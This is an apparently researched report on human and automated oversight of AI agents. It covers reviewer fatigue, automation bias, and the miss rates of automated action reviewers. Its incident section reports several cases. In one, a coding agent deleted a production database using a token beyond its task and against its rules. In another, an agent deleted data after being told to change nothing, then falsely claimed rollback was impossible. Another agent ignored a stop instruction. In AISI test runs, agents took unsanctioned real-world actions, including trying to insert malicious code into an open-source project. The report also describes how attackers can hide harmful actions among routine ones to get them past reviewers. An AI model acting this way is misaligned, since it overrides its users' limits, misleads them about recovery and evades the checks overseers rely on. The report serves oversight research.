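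Trust and the difficulty of checking were the main causes found. People relied on AI more when they were short of time, had too much to do, or found the output hard to verify. In an experiment with 116 people, those who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first underrated it. Overseers may therefore be less careful in an AI agent's second month if it performed perfectly in its first.

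The aircraft study found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew almost nothing tended to avoid it. People who knew a lot struck the best balance. Romeo and Conti suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. One of them tested 124 police officers, who mostly followed recommendations that matched what they already believed. This is confirmation bias, which calls for a different response. A developer who already thinks that an orders table is full of duplicates will readily approve a command to delete them, even if they are sceptical of AI in general.

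The review can't give an overall detection rate because the experiments differed too much and Romeo and Conti chose studies that focused on automation bias or overreliance. It is better evidence about what makes these problems worse than about how common they are.

### People and AI against the better of the two

Catching errors is only part of what a person adds. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that experiments with different scoring could be averaged.

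People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. If results follow a bell curve, the average combined result is at about the 41st percentile of results from the better one alone. The gap was 0.27 for tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer does when approving or refusing.

The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, adding the AI improved on both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. One research team used the same experimental design for different tasks and found both patterns:

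| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only when they are good at the task themselves. This is plausible but untested, and the experiments varied a lot.

The studies were also published between January 2020 and June 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the systems predated today's leading language models and were classifiers, which sort things into categories. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the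 AI, by 0.35.

Only 54 experiments measured AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less evidence. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of experiments show the same pattern. Peer review takes time, so many of these experiments probably used models much weaker than those of late 2026. If newer models are better than people at more tasks, human review may lower average performance more often.

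Individual trials with doctors mostly find that AI help improves their performance little or not at all. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, in which those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points more than the group without it. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes another experiment, in which an AI model read chest X-rays better than 78% of 227 radiologists by one measure, but its help did not improve their average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias.

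Nearly all this research measures performance on a task. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term scores and seldom measured what happened to patients.

### What helps reviewers?

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is poor. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists saw heatmaps, coloured overlays that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they tended to cause overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. A language model's written reasoning may be no better. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased answers removed much of the benefit physicians got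 from AI, and that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not restore it.

The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about explanations. The 2024 one found no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that AI improved people's performance more when it came with explanations. Both could be right about what they measured. An explanation may persuade people to accept good advice, which raises their average score, but also bad advice. A reviewer whose job is to catch errors needs an explanation that makes errors easier to see. In an experiment with 731 people solving mazes, explanations reduced overreliance under some conditions, and were most useful when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. The database's count of affected orders at the approval gate makes checking easier in the same way.

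Displaying the AI's confidence had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis. Jabbour and colleagues tested a stronger version, in which the AI model withheld its bad predictions and showed a notice that it was deferring to the clinician. Accuracy recovered from 50% to 55%, compared with 62% without AI. Unnecessary treatments returned to normal, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of patients who needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this.

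The researchers also used the correct diagnoses, which a real system would not have, to decide which predictions to withhold, so the system withheld every wrong one. At a water works, an operator could take a blank field on the dosing screen as a sign that all is well. A message such as "no reading, check the second sensor" would be safer because the operator would know what to do.

There is better evidence for requiring people to make their own judgment before they see the AI's. Romeo and Conti report an experiment in which 199 people chose ingredient substitutes for meals. Measures that forced people to think, such as making them decide before they saw the AI's answer, reduced their reliance on wrong AI recommendations more than explanations did. In two experiments on judging a defendant's guilt, people who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own view were more likely to agree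 with it when it was wrong.

Having people make their own judgment before they see the machine's doesn't necessarily raise average accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 American physicians to see a language model's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's answer first did clearly better. Physicians without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%).

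The AI in that trial was usually right, and nobody planted errors in its answers, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely was likely to raise their scores. Judging first is therefore probably a good choice for rare, serious actions where the reviewer is there to catch mistakes, but a poor one where the aim is to get the most from a system that is better than its users.

Training in the work itself seems to protect people from AI errors more reliably than general training about AI. Romeo and Conti cite a study of 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds. Those who had training in wound care, and those who were already better at the task, agreed less often with wrong AI recommendations. In a smaller study, students given background knowledge about lending relied less on wrong loan predictions. Warnings can also help. In a hiring experiment with 93 people, those who learned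 that the AI could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and thorough checking led to better decisions. Stressing participants' personal responsibility had no significant effect on how much they checked.

None of these experiments tested a second human reviewer, but the earlier example shows what one could add. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of harmful actions, wrongly reject 5% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently.

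| Rule | Harmful actions stopped, of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 500 |
| Either of two reviewers can reject | 9.6 | 974 |
| Both must reject | 6.4 | 25 |

Letting either reviewer reject an action stops more harmful actions but nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both to reject it removes most false alarms but lets more than a third of the harmful actions through.

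Independence is the doubtful part. If both reviewers read the same misleading summary from the agent, it may fool both. Suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from such a shared cause. Then the pair misses 0.1 + (0.1 × 0.1) = 11% of the harmful actions instead of 4%. Reviewers who know what a colleague decided may also simply agree. The same can happen with a second AI model. Everett and colleagues instructed theirs to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. A second reviewer should therefore get separate evidence and decide without seeing the first decision. (Breast screening has long experience with two readers, which a later section covers.)

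### Can a reviewer make results worse?

Some researchers argue that human oversight often reduces accuracy. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical AI system that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, overseen by doctors who get 80% right. These doctors will have trouble telling which of the system's diagnoses are wrong, and each time they override a correct one, they add an error. The article also warns that people trust AI more when a person is involved, even if that person doesn't improve the results.

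Overriding improves average accuracy only if

share of errors corrected × error rate > share of correct outputs spoiled × (1 − error rate)

Of 100 diagnoses by this system, 10 are wrong. If the doctors correct half of those, they can wrongly change at most 5 of the 90 correct ones before they do more harm than good. This limit gets much stricter as the system improves. For the agent that proposes 10 harmful actions in 10,000, a reviewer who catches 80% of them can wrongly reject only about 1 harmless action in 1,250, but the reviewer in the example wrongly rejects 1 in 20. If every wrong decision counts equally, this review cuts accuracy from 99.9% to 95%, and the company would do better to approve everything.

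But some wrong decisions do more harm than others. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and by that standard the same reviewer may be excellent. If each harmful action costs $500,000, stopping eight of them saves $4 million, while the reviews and wrong refusals cost about $350,000. Average accuracy is the right measure when errors are about equally bad, as in sorting photographs, but a poor one for a database where one command in a thousand could ruin the company.

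This reply only works if people catch the rare disasters, and the experiments offer little direct evidence that they do. It also assumes that a wrong refusal does little harm. When a developer refuses a good command, the agent can propose it again, but in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, a wrong refusal would have left a sick patient untreated. They note that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for these patients. Replacing the AI's decision is riskier than stopping it, because the reviewer's alternative can also be wrong. At the water works, the known safe dose is therefore usually a better response than one the operator invents.

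A person who performs worse than an AI system on average can still catch something it misses. A developer may write worse code than the agent but know that the finance department needs the old orders for an audit. One way to use such knowledge is to divide the work. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study of 227 radiologists, proposes letting AI read the X-rays it is confident about and giving the rest to doctors. This could save a lot of work, but it wouldn't catch the errors the AI makes when it is confident.

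## Does supervision weaken with volume and time?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Engineers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then step in at the hardest moments, but gets little practice because the machine does the ordinary work. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the operator also loses track of what is going on, so the person in charge can become less prepared as the system becomes more capable.

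At the water works, the AI system sets the dose on routine days. The operator has to take over when the river floods and a sensor fails, by which time they may not have set a dose by hand for months.

By contrast, someone who approves a coding agent's commands may make hundreds of decisions a day, nearly all of them trivial, and has to stay alert for an important one.

### Too many requests

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each request can handle 160 in an eight-hour day without breaks. If a company's agents make 2,000 requests a day, it needs 13 reviewers. A single reviewer would have about 14 seconds per request.

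The reviewer is often the developer who gave the agent the task and has other work to do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), most developers found supervising agents demanding even when their workload had decreased. The paper advises managers to count supervision as work and leave time for it.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests were bad, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. But people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

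An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work, and partway through each session the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

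The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. They had less to lose because they weren't working on their own code. Those who had already answered 50 requests may also have been faster clickers from the start. Anthropic published the results to support a feature that replaces manual approval. Still, a test with one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones is much closer to real approval work than the medical experiments, in which up to half of the advice was wrong.

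This result raises the break-even loss in the cost rule. The earlier figure of $25,000 assumed an 80% detection rate. At 13.6%, the break-even loss is about $147,000, and at 5% it is $400,000.

Many people stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and the request didn't make clear what would happen to the files in 31, with some overlap. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code is in the script. People whose files weren't damaged don't submit reports, so these numbers can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

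Experience changes how people supervise. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.)

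Anthropic suggests that these users have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary, which would move them from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". This is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more to begin with.

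### What hospitals learned from alerts

Hospitals have had a similar problem for much longer. Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly, and doctors can override the warnings. According to research cited in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. At one large academic hospital, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four significant alerts per admission. The hospital withdrew the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%.

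When so many alerts are pointless, a doctor who overrides 87% of them may be judging each one correctly, but there is a danger that doctors will stop reading them. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts unread. When the researchers removed two types of alert, about 13,000 a month, prescribing did not change significantly, so those alerts had probably taken up doctors' attention with little benefit.

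Clinicians accepted a narrower alert more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that they accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%) about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Acceptance fell to 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before, perhaps because the clinician already had reason to think it was safe.

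### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Afterwards, the software was on or off depending on the date. The researchers looked only at examinations without AI, and doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these before the software arrived and in 22.4% during the three months after.

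The drop is unlikely to be chance, but AI may not be the cause. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this extra work might explain the drop. The mix of patients also changed somewhat, but the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

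The study also reports that, even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had managed without it a few months earlier. This makes lost skill alone a less convincing explanation. Either the software made up for only part of the lost skill, or something else had made adenomas harder to find for everyone.

A later trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the changes in the table can be compared with the Polish results, but the levels cannot.

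| Doctors | Before AI | Later, without AI | When the later examinations took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | While doctors used AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After the removal of AI |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After the removal of AI |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have had a dependence on the AI that disappears once it is gone. Their own trial could have missed a modest loss, though, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

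*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year Japanese study of 4,712 examinations by 53 doctors, which also found no decline. Without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. Doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a small harmful effect of AI.

The evidence for lost skill in medicine is therefore weak so far. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence and found only the Polish study. But all these doctors still held the instrument and searched the bowel themselves. An operator whose AI system does the whole job gets much less practice, so Bainbridge's argument may apply more strongly at the water works than in the clinic. Some programmers also worry about losing their understanding of the code, including 12 of the 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed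 in *Hedwig* (2026).

### Fewer approvals or better overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents push people out of the loop, because supervising an agent weakens the skills needed to supervise it. Users have to follow the agent while working on their own task, so they take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is right because it passes its tests. These shortcuts save effort but give users less practice at judging the agent's work.

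Training could then make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a model did well. If tired users approve whatever has a smooth, confident summary, training may favour such summaries, which discourage careful reading further. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop but don't measure it. Much of their evidence that people's abilities decline comes from users' own reports or from other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

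One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference doesn't show that people can't adapt, and the higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users suggests that some do.

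Others conclude that people should approve fewer actions and choose more carefully which ones to approve. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. Developers seem to want this too. Of the 21 in the *Hedwig* survey, 11 preferred to check in at important milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

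Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how extra review could reduce safety. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a limit, and then gets worse:

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − limit), but never below 0.2

Software scores 125 possible actions by risk and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer. With a limit of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. Sending too few actions lets dangerous ones through without review, while sending too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones.

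| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges. The high miss rates come partly from the test set, in which two-thirds of the actions were dangerous and many were deliberately hard to judge. Anthropic's testers also got worse with volume, but they started at 17% rather than 100%, so a real reviewer's performance may have much less room to decline.

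Attackers can also exploit volume. In the same simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the software sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 harmless actions gives the attack a 40% chance of success. If it sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

Sending reviewers fewer requests could also help because people object more readily when harmful cases are common. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a filter sends the reviewer 200 actions, including 9 of the harmful ones. About 1 in 22 of the requests the reviewer sees is then harmful, instead of 1 in 1,000 without the filter.

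Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it. The two sides differ mainly on whether that is enough. Requiring fewer approvals reduces tiredness, but it doesn't maintain reviewers' knowledge and may give them even less contact with the work.

### Planted tests, rotation and practice

Airport security software sometimes adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of real luggage to check whether the screener notices. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar check for people who review the work of AI agents. An organisation would plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break, other work or more training. At the online shop, the approval screen could occasionally show a command to delete live orders, which software would block even if the developer approved it.

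Planted tests measure the detection rate, which a company otherwise has to guess. They need to be fairly numerous, though. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the best estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. Pooling results from several reviewers would give a better estimate for the team but not for each person.

The tests also make harmful-looking requests more frequent, so reviewers may become more willing to object. However, the tests only measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that testers thought to plant, and reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge employees' performance.

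To address tiredness, the company could give reviewers breaks or move them to other work after, say, 50 requests. Anthropic's experiment suggests that this has limits, because testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. If fresh reviewers miss that many, the company needs to improve the requests themselves.

The Polish results cast slight doubt on the obvious remedy for lost skill, which is regular work without the AI system. Doctors did 648 of their 1,382 later examinations without AI, and detection fell in those. If AI caused the fall, switching it off on some days did not prevent it. Longer periods without AI might work better, which would fit the Norwegian results, but neither study tested this.

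With batching, the agent finishes a logical piece of work and a person reviews all of it together. Suppose the 2,000 daily requests fall into 100 batches and each batch takes 12 minutes to review. The company then needs three reviewers instead of 13, and the reviewers can see how the actions fit together. This works for changes to a test copy, where everything can wait for review. It doesn't work for actions that take effect immediately, unless the reviewer approves a plan beforehand. In that case, something has to check that the agent keeps to the plan.

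### Letting another AI system review

Developers increasingly give the first check to another AI system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex runs in a restricted environment and needs approval before it does anything outside it. A separate agent approves or denies each request based on what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do.

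In an example from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the restricted environment. Without an automated reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. If the same share of requests reached a person at the company with 2,000 requests a day, someone would need to handle about eight of them, or 25 minutes of work.

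But the person never sees the harmful actions that the automated reviewer approves. The developers have published how often the reviewer approved such actions in tests. In the table, an overeager action is one where the agent tries to finish the task by going beyond what the user allowed.

| Automated reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
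| Anthropic, early version | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7% |
| OpenAI | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |

Results can be far worse on unclear cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in a stress test of 128 ambiguous server administration tasks, Anthropic's reviewer missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of these were edits to project files, which the reviewer doesn't check. Ordinary work contains fewer such cases, but a company that lets agents run its servers should expect some.

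Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the 17% miss rate. A quick filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check then reviews them. The slower check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

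An automated reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer are part of the same model. Suppose a reviewer misses 60% of the harmful actions that come from a misunderstanding it shares with the agent, and 10% of the rest. If shared misunderstandings cause half of the harmful actions, the reviewer misses 35% overall. A test that uses only artificial errors from another source might not reveal this higher miss rate.

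Anthropic removes one shared cause of failure by hiding the agent's explanations and the material it has read from the reviewer model, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the reviewer. But the reviewer also loses useful context, such as where the agent found the name of a job it wants to cancel. Hiding text also can't remove weaknesses that both models learned in training.

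Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer offers no guarantees and that testers misled it. It also isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do harm inside the restricted environment, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

People and automated reviewers can also miss the same dangers. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the software's. Having the testers and the software both check every command would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

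Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A reviewer who gets a few serious requests a day, with good evidence and time to read it, is in a much better position than a tester clicking through dozens. The experiment didn't measure how much better that reviewer would do, but a company could measure this by planting a few test cases among the real requests.

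## What have digital incidents shown about each layer?

A real incident can test all of an organisation's layers of safeguards at once, including some that nobody had planned to rely on, whereas experiments usually test one safeguard at a time. Three incidents from 2026 and one from 2012 are documented well enough to examine layer by layer.

### A deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder described the incident the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account a few days later (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

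The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found a login mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. To do that it needed a token, a secret key that programs use like a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token also worked on the live system, and the agent deleted the live volume.

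The two accounts differ on whether Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. He says PocketOS created this one only to add and remove web addresses, and nothing warned the company that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab replies that Railway does offer narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project and environment, and that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

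Both could be largely right. The narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list limit which part of an account a program can reach but, except for a login scheme for outside apps, not what it can do there. A token for the staging environment alone would have kept the agent away from the live volume. But a token for changing the company's web addresses probably has to reach the live system, where it could also delete data. Least privilege had failed before the agent started work, and both companies contributed to that failure.

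The agent also had written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the rules didn't stop it from deleting the volume. When Crane later asked why it had done so, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but the model produced the explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command.

Railway did have a good safeguard against this mistake. If someone deleted a volume through its website, as people normally do, the deletion took effect only after 48 hours, and the customer could cancel it until then. But the agent used the API (a set of commands that one program can send to another), where deletion was immediate.

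Backups were the next layer, but Railway stored the volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself, so PocketOS lost access to both together. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails as people arrived to collect their cars.

Railway also kept disaster backups at another site as a last layer, and it eventually used them to recover the data. Both sides agree on this, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, partly, it seems, because the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. The rental firms had to get through a Saturday without the data.

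Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to backups. The delay protects against the deletion of a whole volume, but not necessarily against a command that deletes data inside a working database. Another customer who had run such a command asked for the same rescue in a thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply was that the two situations were very different, because Railway's snapshot was there for deleted volumes. The online shop's coding agent poses the same risk as that customer's command, because it might empty one table and leave the rest of the database running.

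Two earlier cases involved failures that the PocketOS case did not. In July 2025 an agent made by the company Replit deleted live data belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to change nothing. It then wrote that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would not have used a recovery layer that worked.

In the other case, which Crane dates to December 2025, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent. A user who needs a reliable stop therefore has to end the program or cancel its login.

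### Limits and halts in stock trading

Stock markets have used automatic limits and forced pauses for much longer. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software lost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software followed fixed rules and used no AI, but like a coding agent, it acted faster than people could follow. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, reconstructed the events in its 2013 order against the firm.

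Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. On that server, a setting meant for the new code switched on an old function that Knight had stopped using years before. The old function kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. While handling 212 small customer orders, it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

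Knight had several chances to prevent this. Nobody checked the technician's work. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Together these positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit of $2 million would have stopped the trading almost at once.

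The first attempted repair made matters worse. Under great pressure, staff wrongly suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, believing they were rolling back to a good state. This switched on the old function on those servers as well.

An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the market if it exceeds a preset financial limit or looks like a mistake. The requirement had been in force for about a year, but Knight had still not connected a hard limit to the software that needed it. The firm paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

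Exchanges have their own layer, the trading halt, which pauses a stock or the whole market when prices move too far. It gave Knight little help because it responds to prices, and Knight's losses came from the size of its positions. At the time, exchanges paused a stock if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, except during the first 15 minutes of the trading day. Most of the 154 stocks involved never moved that much.

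Trading halts have a mixed record at what they are designed to do. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Prices steadied just after an automatic five-second pause in the main stock-index future, which suggests that even a very short stop can break a chain of automatic selling. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, a 7% fall halted the whole American market for 15 minutes on each of four days. The fall did not reach 13%, which would have caused a second halt, on any of those days. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.

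China had a much worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall in the stock market and closure for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days. The second time, it reached the 7% threshold about a minute after reopening from the 15-minute halt, and the regulator dropped the scheme. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it comes, so a threshold set too close to ordinary price movements can speed up the fall.

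Too many separate trading halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual stocks and funds 1,278 times, and traders struggled to value funds when some of the funds' holdings weren't trading.

A company that wants to pause an AI agent automatically may need only a short pause to interrupt a runaway process, but the threshold needs to be well outside normal operation, and the pause has to cover all the parts that depend on one another. The Chinese problem came from traders' fear of being locked out of the market, so it probably matters less for a coding agent than for AI systems that trade against each other.

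### Unsanctioned actions during a test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether they can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, some agents it was testing went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
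|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs in 43 is a high share, but it isn't a rate for ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by the intended route, though agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents understood that their actions were real.

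In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. In another case, a member of the public suspected that some code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it writes that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

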